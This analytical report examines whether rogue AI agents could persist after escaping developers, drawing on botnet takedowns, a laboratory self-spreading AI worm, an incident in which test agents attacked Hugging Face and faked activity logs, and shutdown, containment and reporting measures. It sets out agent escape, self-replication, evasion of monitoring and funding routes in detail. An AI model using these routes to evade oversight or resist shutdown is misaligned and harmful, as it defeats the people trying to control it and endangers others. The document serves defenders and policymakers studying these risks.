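Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, stayed open for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it in April 2022 for serving criminals. On 6 March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized its domain names and servers, and the US Justice Department reported freezing more than $26 million. Tether also froze coins that Garantex valued at about $28 million, though the two sums may overlap. Garantex suspended trading and withdrawals that day. Police in India arrested one of its administrators later that month.

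The freeze had a larger effect than the amount suggests, because customers could not withdraw the money that remained at Garantex. That amount was tiny compared with the $96 billion in transactions that the Justice Department says the exchange had processed since 2019, but most of the $96 billion had long since passed through. The business soon moved to a successor, Grinex, which the US Treasury said Garantex's staff had created. By the time the Treasury sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, customer deposits had moved there and it had handled billions of dollars.

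Stablecoin issuers can act faster than police because they don't have to seize any equipment. In November 2023 Tether froze about $225 million connected to a fraud and human trafficking group in South-East Asia, but it had taken investigators several months to find the right addresses. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in 2025 that delays before Tether's freezes took effect had let holders move about $78 million since 2017.

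An issuer cannot freeze coins it did not create. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, mostly in ether, a cryptocurrency with no issuer that could freeze it. Exchanges and investigators around the world helped Bybit, but two months later its chief executive reported that less than 4% of the money had been frozen.

These cases suggest that authorities could seize an agent's money if they knew its addresses and it kept the money with an exchange or in stablecoins. An agent that got out of a test run might leave enough records for its developer to identify its wallet. One that had been running elsewhere for months would be harder to trace, though every payment would add to the public record.

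Freezing the agent's funds would mainly prevent it from renewing server leases or replacing machines it lost. Its existing servers would keep running until their leases ended, and MaxiDed's riskiest customers typically paid for about a month at a time. To shut the agent down sooner, defenders would have to find the machines or persuade the host to act.

### Whether money or identity is the tighter limit

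Identity looks like the tighter limit at present, because an agent would have much more trouble getting hired and collecting payment than doing the work. Qu and colleagues cite one AI company's figure of about a dollar an hour for running an agent, or roughly $720 a month if it runs continuously. At $600 for an average project in the Remote Labor Index, one or two accepted projects a month would cover that. The company's figure is self-reported and applies only to certain configurations, but even if the true cost were several times higher, the best models could probably do enough acceptable work to pay it.

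The gap may also be widening. The best success rate on the index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, while agents are no closer to having a legal identity. This barrier could weaken too if models get better at impersonating people. But banks, marketplaces and cloud companies can tighten their checks, and they have reasons unrelated to rogue agents for doing so.

Money would be the harder problem for an agent that avoided every identity check. It would have to earn cryptocurrency from people who didn't care whom they were paying, then buy computing power from the few sellers who didn't care who was buying. Crime might pay better than lawful work, but it would give victims and police a reason to look for the agent. METR has estimated how much criminal income agents could capture.

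A human accomplice could solve both problems by lending the agent a name, a bank account and a cloud account. The accomplice could also keep the agent's earnings or switch the agent off. Freezing funds would not stop an agent that ran entirely on stolen computing power.

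## Where does the comparison with botnets hold, and where does it fail?

An agent that ran entirely on stolen computing power would, like a botnet, depend on machines whose owners don't know who else is using them. People who warn about rogue agents often call such a network a botnet, while sceptics reply that it would be nothing like one. The sceptics also have a point, because an AI model needs a great deal from the machine it runs on, while ordinary botnet software needs almost nothing.

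### METR's rogue replication argument

In July 2023 METR, then known as ARC Evals, described a danger it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". Pan and colleagues quote its definition, the capacity of agents to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems "in the wild". An agent might earn money from freelance work or cybercrime and use the money to run copies, which could then do the same. METR did not require the agent to steal its own weights. One of its test tasks was to write a new agent that used OpenAI's paid service, and such a copy would stop working once OpenAI closed the account.

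METR returned to the subject in November 2024 with its "rogue replication" threat model. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate threat. METR argued that agents could earn income, use it to buy computing power, and set up clusters of machines hidden from the authorities. It concluded that shutting down these clusters would be impractical, but gave replication a low priority as a threshold for judging how dangerous a model is.

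At current rental prices, an agent would need the income of a very successful criminal to run a thousand copies of itself, but a modest criminal's income would pay for a few dozen. Palisade's paper puts the data-centre processor that ran its 27-billion-parameter model at $1 to $2 an hour, so a thousand copies with one processor each would cost roughly $700,000 to $1.5 million a month. MaxiDed's entire takings over more than seven years would have paid for two to five months of that, and the $99 million that prosecutors attribute to the operator of 911 S5 would have paid for more than five years.

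The last step of the argument is harder to judge because no published case tests it with an AI agent. A hidden cluster needs power, a building and a network connection, and their suppliers can withdraw them, but METR's conclusion is about clusters that nobody has found. The worry is reasonable, since investigators have often taken years to find criminal servers.

AI companies also gave replication less weight over time. Anthropic first made it a trigger for stricter safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy, then reduced it to a "checkpoint" in October 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists the organization's main work as assessing the risk of losing control of advanced AI, measuring capabilities and testing how well automated monitors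 work.

The evidence that agents could replicate has grown stronger. Agents have now copied themselves onto machines they broke into, and the best models can do far more paid work than in 2024. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Five months later, OpenAI's agents kept a joint project going for about five days, although individual runs ended during that time. The length of task that agents can complete alone is also growing faster. The safety report put the doubling time at seven months on average since 2019, while Palisade cites a 2026 METR estimate of about four months.

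### Amodei's warning of a persistent botnet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that a swarm of agents with motives similar to those of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but with greater abilities, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027) such a swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

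Amodei cited the botnet as one reason AI companies, including his own, should improve their models more slowly, but he gave no probability for it. The July attack supports his claim about motives fairly well, because the agents attacked outsiders without being told to. It is much weaker evidence for a persistent botnet, because those agents never ran their model outside OpenAI.

Security specialists objected within days, and Sabin (2026) collected their arguments in *The agents that could take over the internet — or not*. The most detailed came from Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Lee pointed out that a traditional botnet costs little to run once its operators have hijacked the devices, whereas a swarm of AI agents also needs models and computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, the company can watch them and cut them off.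 If they use an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computing power. Lee said that either constraint gives defenders a clear means of control that they have never had over a botnet.

Lee is right about the first case. In the second, an agent might steal computing power instead of paying for it, as researchers had already shown in a laboratory. Stealing would ease the constraint but not remove it, because the agent would still have to find machines that can run its model.

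Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, called taking over the whole internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. This is a strong objection to Amodei's wording, but it matters less for persistence, because a small network can last. The Sality botnet had only about 15,000 machines when police disrupted it after 23 years.

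Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that its proponents skip the steps between concept and reality. Sabin likewise notes that Amodei gave few specifics. Laboratory agents have now carried out some of those steps by breaking into machines, installing a working model and starting further copies. But they have not yet shown that they can keep enough machines to sustain a botnet while competent defenders try to remove them.

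Sabin also points out that OpenAI switched off safeguards before the July test, so the agents are a poor guide to its public products. This is less reassuring for open-weight models, because whoever runs one can leave the safeguards out.

### Large damage without total control

Other specialists thought agents could do enormous harm without controlling the internet. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" and would only have to break into a few widely used software providers to affect the whole world. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", because thousands of agents making good enough decisions very quickly could cause serious disruption.

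Two worms that spread in 2017 did serious damage without containing an AI model, though neither took over the internet. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to an estimate cited in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

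These cases also show that a worm does not have to persist for long to cause serious damage. It can do most of its harm in a few days, before anyone has organised a response, and victims may spend months rebuilding their systems after it has gone. Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars would still be at least ten times the damage from NotPetya, and $200 billion would be twenty times.

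Breaking into a supplier does not guarantee wide reach, though. Softaculous believes the false update in August reached only a handful of servers, so Madduluri's scenario would require a more popular product or an attacker who keeps control of the update system for longer.

### How much memory a model needs

Engineers can shrink a model's weights by storing each parameter less precisely, at some cost in quality. Half a byte per parameter is near the low end of common practice, and gives these sizes:

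| Parameters | Memory for the weights | Smallest common machine that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with several data-centre processors |
| 122 billion | 61 GB | A server with one 80 GB data-centre processor |
| 27 billion | 13.5 GB | A computer with a good gaming graphics card |
| 14 billion | 7 GB | A recent home computer |

These are minimum figures, because the machine also has to hold the text the agent is working on, and developers often release weights in a more precise, larger form. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, or 1,000 GB.

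A home router usually has under 1 GB of memory and needs most of it to run. Even with 1 GB free, it could hold a model of only two billion parameters, far smaller than any that has copied itself after a break-in. Many devices could in principle share one large model, but a trillion-parameter model would need more than 500 routers working as a single computer over home internet connections, and it would stall whenever somebody unplugged one of them.

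An agent could use the cameras and routers in a botnet like Aisuru to relay traffic or flood a website, but not to run a capable model. The device counts of recent botnets are therefore a poor guide to how many copies of an agent could exist. Botnets of personal computers, such as Emotet and Qakbot, are a closer comparison.

A home computer that can hold a model may still run it very slowly. To produce each fragment of a word, the computer has to read nearly all of an ordinary model's weights from memory. If it reads 50 GB a second, a 7 GB model can produce about seven fragments a second at best. Guan and colleagues found that an agent needed hundreds of requests to its model for each machine it attacked. At that speed, 300 requests with answers of 500 fragments each would take about six hours, not counting the time needed to process the model's instructions. The owner might also notice that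 the computer had slowed down.

The machines that matter most are then servers with data-centre processors at cloud companies, universities and businesses that work with AI, and home computers with powerful graphics cards. Guan and colleagues note that manufacturers have shipped millions of processors in the classes used in their study, though few internet-reachable servers have one. The home computers are more numerous, but their owners turn them off at night and notice when games run badly.

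Smaller models are harder to notice when an agent copies them over a network. At 100 megabits a second, a 500 GB model takes about 11 hours to copy, while a 7 GB model takes about nine minutes, no longer than an ordinary game update. Running a small model still keeps the processor busy, however.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) considers shutdown relatively straightforward if the AI systems run only in data centres, but says that if many copies run on consumer hardware or a botnet, tracking them down could be very difficult or effectively impossible. Limited memory makes it harder for an agent to run many copies on such machines today, but this would be less of an obstacle if small models became much more capable.

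### A laboratory worm with its own model

Guan and colleagues built the closest thing yet to an AI botnet. Their worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor. Only machines with such a processor were meant to run the model. Copies of the worm on less powerful devices sent prompts to those machines and acted on the output, so these devices could still help the worm spread.

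The researchers released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. In seven days without human help, it gained full control of an average of 23 machines and copied itself to 20. It also attacked three machines through flaws that became public only after the model's training, using published information supplied during the run. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, so patching only last year's known flaws would not have kept it out.

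The worm could spread easily because every machine on the network had at least one weakness, each could reach all the others, and no active defences were running. The researchers deliberately omitted features for hiding and resisting removal, and the worm left consistent traces, such as repeated connections to unusual network ports. It took about five days to reach half the network, whereas WannaCry spread across the world in that time.

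Another limitation, which bears directly on Lee's objection, is that the worm's reasoning in the main trials ran on a shared pool of processors that the researchers supplied. The trials therefore did not test whether it could run on stolen ones. In a separate test, the worm set up a working model on a captured machine in about 69% of 32 attempts. Together, the results make a self-supporting worm plausible, but the researchers did not run one from start to finish on stolen processors alone.

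The worm depends on machines that can run its model, much as a botnet depends on its command servers, except that the worm can add more of them whenever it captures a suitable machine. Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to have processors that could run the model. Copies on the other 28 would be unable to plan an attack if they lost every machine running the model for them. Guan and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that no single point of control could stop the worm, and that disabling any subset of its machines would leave the rest working.

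If Amodei's botnet came soon, it might have this arrangement. A few powerful machines would run the model, and many more ordinary devices would carry out its instructions. If the powerful machines belonged to an AI company, the company could end the operation by stopping the model. Like Conficker's, the infected devices would still be a nuisance, but nobody would be directing them.

### How quickly small models are catching up

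Two gaps in capability determine when a persistent agent becomes more practical. The AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that the best open-weight models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Models small enough to run on an ordinary machine are further behind. An agent can't spread widely until both gaps close, because the top open-weight models also need expensive servers.

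At copying itself, at least, the small model Qwen3.6-27B has come close to the large ones. It matched GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test, which appeared only about two months after GPT-5.4's release. Palisade also tested two models from successive generations with the same number of parameters, and the success rate rose from zero for the older one to 13% for the newer, so newer models can evidently do more with the same memory. Palisade notes that both of the newer small models are within the size Epoch AI considers suitable for consumer graphics cards, although Palisade ran them on data-centre processors.

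Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the same trend in training. He cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is very wide, and it concerns training a model rather than the memory needed to run one. He also stresses that running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train a leading model that then runs on a few, so anyone who gets hold of the weights can do without almost all of that hardware.

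Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who helped investigate the July attack, expects many of today's frightening abilities to be commonplace in open models "in a couple years". She argues in a podcast interview, Dwarkesh's *Ajeya Cotra*, that the leading closed models will remain the greater worry because they will be far ahead again by then. Her timescale is longer than the measured gap, perhaps because she has in mind a whole attack like July's rather than scores on separate tests.

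Whether her argument applies to persistence depends on what defenders do. Companies could use the best models to find and fix their weaknesses before a weaker agent reached them. But many botnets have run on machines that nobody updates, and a better model at a security company doesn't protect those machines. A small open model might never break into a well-run bank but still find enough neglected machines to keep running.

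### The comparison point by point

The table compares a criminal botnet with a rogue agent. In the last column, "agent" marks differences that would make an agent harder to remove than a botnet, and "defender" marks those that would make it easier to remove.

| Point | Criminal botnet | Rogue agent | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Almost nothing per device | Rented or stolen processors, kept busy | Defender |
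| Size | Up to millions of cheap devices | Limited by machines that can run the model | Defender |
| Human operator | People usually repair and rebuild it | Could do this work itself | Agent |
| Arrest | Can remove the people who would rebuild | No operator to arrest | Agent |
| Adapting after losses | Skilled people write new versions | Can change its methods, but less reliably | Neither |
| Model company | None needed | Needed only if company-hosted | Defender if company-hosted, neither if self-run |

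If the agent steals its processors, their owner pays for them, so the defender's cost advantage is smaller than Lee suggests. But the agent would be harder to hide than a botnet. A botnet program can sit on a camera for years doing almost nothing, which gives the camera's owner no reason to look for it. An agent's model has to use an expensive processor whenever the agent plans its next step. The agent could run its model rarely to avoid notice, but it would then be slow to replace lost machines.

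Botnet malware's size advantage is likely to shrink first. If a model that fits in 7 GB could do what Palisade's 27-billion-parameter model does now, many home computers could run it, though slowly. Routers and cameras would still be too small.

An agent's biggest advantage over a botnet would be that it needs no human operator. Conficker could not adapt once defenders had cut it off from its owners, whereas an agent with its own weights would not need orders. Guan and colleagues' worm worked for a week without anyone in charge, and several times it rewrote its own code after failed attempts. However, it did not have to find money, deal with a hosting company or outwit a security team, as botnet operators do after a takedown.

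A rogue AI agent would leave police with no one to arrest, but this matters less than it may seem because they have often had to fight botnets without arrests. Many botnet operators live in countries that will not extradite them. The threat of arrest or of losing their money does make some criminals stop, but an agent pursuing a task might take neither into account.

Adaptation is the hardest part of the comparison to judge. People rebuilt six of the nine botnets described above, sometimes within weeks, so an agent would have to be very good to improve on them. It might work faster, as Google's agent did when it replaced a criminal's command server in six minutes. But in Guan and colleagues' trials, 56% of attempts to take control of a machine failed, mostly because the model wrote faulty attack code. Retrying made up for this on a network with no defenders, but on a real network each failed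 attempt could alert defenders to the worm.

Dependence on a model company is the clearest difference from botnets, and the easiest for criminals to remove. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen malicious users switch to open models after running into Claude's safeguards, according to Sabin. The open models are less capable, but no company can take them away. A rogue agent built on a closed model can't switch as easily, because the open model would be a different system that the agent would have to instruct to continue its task.

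### An agent inside an AI company

The comparison with botnets fails almost completely in the case that worries Cotra most, a "rogue deployment" in which agents keep running secretly on an AI company's own computers without any employee having started them. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes her view, from late August 2026, that leading agents would probably be able to set one up in six months. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes her as saying that the July attack was "far more severe than I expected".

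Cotra also wrote that the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", which would start with a takeover of the AI company. This figure is her personal judgement. Her six-month forecast covers only the hidden deployment, but she thinks a takeover could plausibly follow if the hidden agents recruited newer models and weakened the company's monitoring.

Cotra's reasoning starts from the limits on the July agents, which had fixed budgets and could not start new agents of their own. She told Dwarkesh that if one agent had found an easy way to start new ones, it would probably have told the others. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a cluster at OpenAI, but they were so conspicuous that security staff soon noticed. She thinks they were conspicuous because they paid little attention to people, and that slightly different circumstances could have made them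 more careful. She therefore considers it a "losing battle" to secure test environments without changing agents' motivations, as she said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

An agent inside an AI company would avoid most of the difficulties a botnet of AI agents would face. The company already has the right processors, pays for the electricity and stores the weights nearby. Large model files, busy machines and thousands of legitimate agents are normal there. For these reasons, Cotra considers computing power much easier to get inside a company than outside.

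Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, thought agents might manage it outside too. He cited Hugging Face's finding that the July agents had left programs on 11 of its machines that restarted themselves, so the company had to wipe and rebuild a main cluster. He asked whether agents couldn't find other computers that were at least as poorly protected. They probably could, but models at OpenAI still directed the programs on Hugging Face's machines, and a lasting deployment elsewhere would need its own models.

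Agents in the insider case are vulnerable because a single company owns every machine and can turn them all off. No police force or hosting company has ever had that much control over a botnet. But the company has to know the agents are there, and it may be reluctant to stop its own research to look for them. After the July attack, OpenAI took ten days to find and shut down every version of a model that was making no attempt to hide.

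## Who could shut such an agent down, and what would keep it from getting that far?

Once an agent runs outside an AI company, no single organisation can turn off every copy. Several organisations supply the agent's machine, connection, addresses and money, and each can withdraw only what it supplies.

| Who | What it can cut off | On what authority | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Access to models on its own servers | Ownership of the servers and its terms of service | Copies running from weights on other people's machines |
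| Cloud or hosting company | The rented server and the customer's account | Its contract with the customer | Servers at other companies |
| Upstream provider | A network's connection through it to the rest of the internet | Its contract with that network | The machine itself, and the network's other connections |
| Address registry | The registration of an address block | Its agreement with the holder, for example after fraud | The machine, and networks that still accept the route |
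| Domain registrar | A domain name | Its contract with the holder, or a court order | Programs that use numerical addresses or another name |
| Payment firm | Cards, accounts and some stablecoins | Its terms, sanctions law or a court order | Stolen computing power, rent already paid, and coins with no issuer |
| Machine owner | Everything running on the machine | Ownership | Copies on other machines |
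| Police | Servers, domain names and money they can seize | Warrants and other court orders | Most things abroad, unless police there help |

The host, the machine's owner, and police who seize the machine can stop the model itself. The model company can stop it only if the agent still uses the company's servers. The others can cut an agent off from the network or make it harder to pay for the next server, but a model on a disconnected machine keeps running.

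Many of these powers come from contracts, so a company that thinks a customer has broken its terms can act within minutes, without asking a judge. If it decides not to act, somebody has to persuade its suppliers or get a court order.

### An agent on a rented server

Suppose an agent is running on a server rented through an architecture firm's stolen cloud account. The firm may notice a higher bill, since one data-centre processor at $1 to $2 an hour adds roughly $700 to $1,500 a month. The cloud company might notice sooner, if an account that normally stores drawings starts keeping an expensive processor busy all day. Someone whose systems the agent has attacked might also complain. All of them would probably suspect a human criminal, because criminals often steal cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency. The mistake does little harm at this stage, because the right response starts the same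 way for a human criminal as for an agent.

The cloud company should act first, because it controls the server and its contract normally lets it suspend a hacked account. Its staff should disconnect the server from the network before switching it off. This protects everyone else and preserves the server's memory, which may include the agent's task and the keys it was using. Staff can then copy the memory and the disk and shut the server down. If they can't disconnect it quickly and it is harming people, they should switch it off even though they will lose the evidence in memory.

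Meanwhile, the company locks the account, cancels its access keys and looks for other servers rented through it. The architecture firm has to identify its own servers, or the company could delete the firm's work along with the agent.

The next job is to find out what was running. A very large file of weights would suggest an AI model rather than a mining program. Staff can check whether the file's digital fingerprint matches that of a published open-weight model. If it does, the model's developer cannot switch it off. If it matches nothing, the weights could be an altered open model or a stolen closed one, so the cloud company should urgently contact the main developers. If the server holds only an access key to a company's model, that company can revoke the key and check where else it was used.

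The cloud company can't inspect servers elsewhere, but its network records may show which ones the agent contacted. It can warn the hosts of those servers, which can then act under their own contracts. Police can demand records from companies that refuse to help, seize equipment and ask for assistance abroad. Privacy law limits what a host may hand over without a court order, though it often makes exceptions for emergencies. The upstream provider and the address registry become involved only if another copy turns up at a host that ignores complaints.

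Investigators will need the copies of the disk and memory, the login, payment and network records, and a log of what the responders did and when. Much of this disappears quickly. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that early signs are often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so companies need to record them beforehand. If an AI developer turns out to be involved, investigators will also want complete transcripts, interviews with staff, a way to search the training data, and the ability to run the models again, which METR called for in a proposal described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

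Saved files helped OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their investigations in July. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials found in those files. It had also found the account where the agents had stored them and the name of an OpenAI server. If either company had deleted everything, they might have taken much longer to make the connection.

Working out who is responsible would be harder if the agent had spread across several countries. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution emerged as a key need because it would shape how other countries responded. A government that mistook a rogue agent for a foreign attack could retaliate against the country whose help it needed to shut the agent down.

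### Drastic measures against a global rogue AI

RAND, an American research organisation, has also studied what a government could do if all of this failed. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumed that a rogue AI had spread or was about to spread around the world, and that it threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. He considered three measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, though he thinks they are probably critical to any overall strategy.

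The most extreme measure is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, the power grid might fail while the AI's computers survived, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

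Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubts that any country could do it alone. The largest carriers could make most of the internet unreachable by withdrawing their routes, but many of them are outside the United States. Disabling the central domain name servers looks easier, since nine of the twelve organisations that run them are American. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but a program that already had the numerical addresses it needed could keep communicating. Physically disconnecting the internet exchanges would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and traffic could still travel over private cables and satellites.

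A shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control, military operations and the control systems of power and water plants. Vermeer expects massive economic harm but does not estimate the amount. Every copy of the AI would still be running when the internet went down, and people would have to find and remove the copies without using the internet to coordinate.

The third measure is to release other AI programs, either to use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or to find the rogue AI and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two, though still highly speculative. The programs searching for the rogue AI could have whole data centres to themselves, while it would have to run on whatever machines it could find. But a program capable enough to defeat it might also escape human control, and would have to enter other people's computers,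 which raises the same legal problems as when police remove botnet malware.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work against an extremely capable AI that has already spread. He therefore considers prevention very important, and he says governments should plan together before a crisis. But if an agent had only a few dozen copies on known servers, the hosts could switch them off one at a time with little effect on anyone else. Vermeer prefers less damaging measures where defenders can identify specific targets.

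### Keeping weights inside the company

The most direct way to stop a closed model from persisting elsewhere is to protect its weights. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage, removed copies from research systems, and began changing the keys that protect them. Keeping fewer copies in fewer places gives agents fewer chances to find one, and would also make it easier to shut down every version of a model.

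Limiting how much data can leave a research system each day also helps, because it slows the copying of large models. At 1 GB a day, a 500 GB model would take well over a year to copy out, but a 7 GB model would take only a week. Staff would have to exempt legitimate transfers, and a model could be copied out through any of those exemptions.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft or unauthorised changes. The version in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers threats from inside and outside the company. Developers must follow what they publish, but the law sets no minimum level of security.

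None of this can contain an open-weight model, so it can only delay an agent that would be satisfied with one.

### Closing the routes out of test environments

The July agents had no direct internet access but got out through a package server. OpenAI says it now blocks indirect access too during high-risk tests, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages when a task needs them. Untrusted code has to run inside a virtual machine, which separates it from the host computer. Two independent sets of network controls surround it, so an agent that gets past one still has to get past the other.

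OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and tools to stop every run of a particular test at once. It was still building some of these when it published the plans in August. If they work, staff should not have to spend ten days searching for forgotten copies of a model, as they did in July.

OpenAI has also set time limits for responding to alerts. AI monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. In July, staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

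OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but attacks are easier to catch once they have been studied. Staff also received an alert in June and let the test continue. The requirement that staff pause unless they can rule out a problem may therefore matter more than better detection.

These changes apply to only one company. METR's Ajeya Cotra told Axios that AI developers need rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI itself wants California to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and testing. A company that has already paid for such measures has a commercial interest in making its competitors pay too, but that does not make the proposal wrong.

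### Checks on customers who rent computing power

Sellers of computing power could make it harder for an agent to rent a server. The joint guidance from NCSC New Zealand and its partners recommends that internet providers ask new customers for proof of identity, company details and bank details. Providers can test the bank details with a one-cent payment. The guidance also recommends making the customer send a verification code to the provider, because bulletproof hosts often use email addresses and phone numbers that can receive messages but not send them. The usual check, in which the provider sends the customer a code, does not catch these hosts.

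Cloud companies could use the same checks, but these would not have stopped the agent in the example above, because the architecture firm was a genuine customer. Checking again when a customer suddenly orders something unusual would help more against stolen accounts. A phone call to the firm before it rented its first data-centre processor would probably have exposed the theft.

Rules for large-scale computing would also miss small rentals. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made cloud companies report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. An escaped agent would be running a finished model, perhaps on a single processor, as thousands of students and small businesses do. If sellers checked only customers who rented 100 or more processors, an agent could avoid the check by running 20 copies at each of 50 companies instead of a thousand at one. To notice that,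 the sellers would have to share information about their customers, including lawful ones.

### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

Other companies can protect themselves from an escaped agent only if they hear about it. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

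Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the July attack may not have counted as an incident that must be reported. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. They think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

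California's officials reached the same conclusion. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, a deputy director of the emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The office later said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. After the hearing, METR and Redwood Research published their findings, which included agents faking parts of their own activity logs. This is better evidence of deception than officials had at the time, but it does not show whether the risk of catastrophe had increased.

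For persistence, the definition's more serious gap is that it counts theft of a model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer that found its model running on a server abroad might have nothing to report until someone was hurt, unless it decided that the escape met all the conditions for deception. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even without harm.

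New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An earlier version defined reportable incidents more broadly. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, they included unauthorised access to weights and a model acting without a user's request, if these events suggested that the model could cause critical harm. Arnold and Llerena note that the final law uses exactly the same narrower definition as California and Illinois.

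The EU's reporting triggers fit an escaped agent better. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) notes that the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines, which BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the two-day deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the problem, and that a reasonable suspicion that its model was the cause is enough to trigger it.

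It is still unclear whether the AI Act covers models under test. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may not have been required to file its report to the EU on the July attack. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the Act, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's AI Office has nonetheless sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites Euronews. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could begin in December and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

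Even the shortest of these deadlines is too long to help contain an agent. Palisade's agent spread to three more machines in less than three hours. OpenAI publicly disclosed the July attack the day after linking it to its own models, sooner than any of these laws would have required. Reports to governments are more useful for learning what went wrong and preparing for the next incident.

Incident reports may also never reach the companies that could act. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law and lets officials pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not list cloud companies as recipients. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies as well.

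### Responsibility for an agent with no operator

None of these laws requires anyone to find and stop an agent that nobody is operating. They place duties on developers, which works if the developer is known and the model is large enough. Under SB 53, large developers must explain how they manage the risk of a model causing a catastrophe by evading their control. But a developer has no power to remove a model once it is running on somebody else's machine.

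SB 53 excludes smaller models because it applies only to those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 27 billion parameters would need to train on about 600 trillion fragments to reach the threshold, far more than developers of such models have reported using. So the law would not cover a model like the one that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's test.

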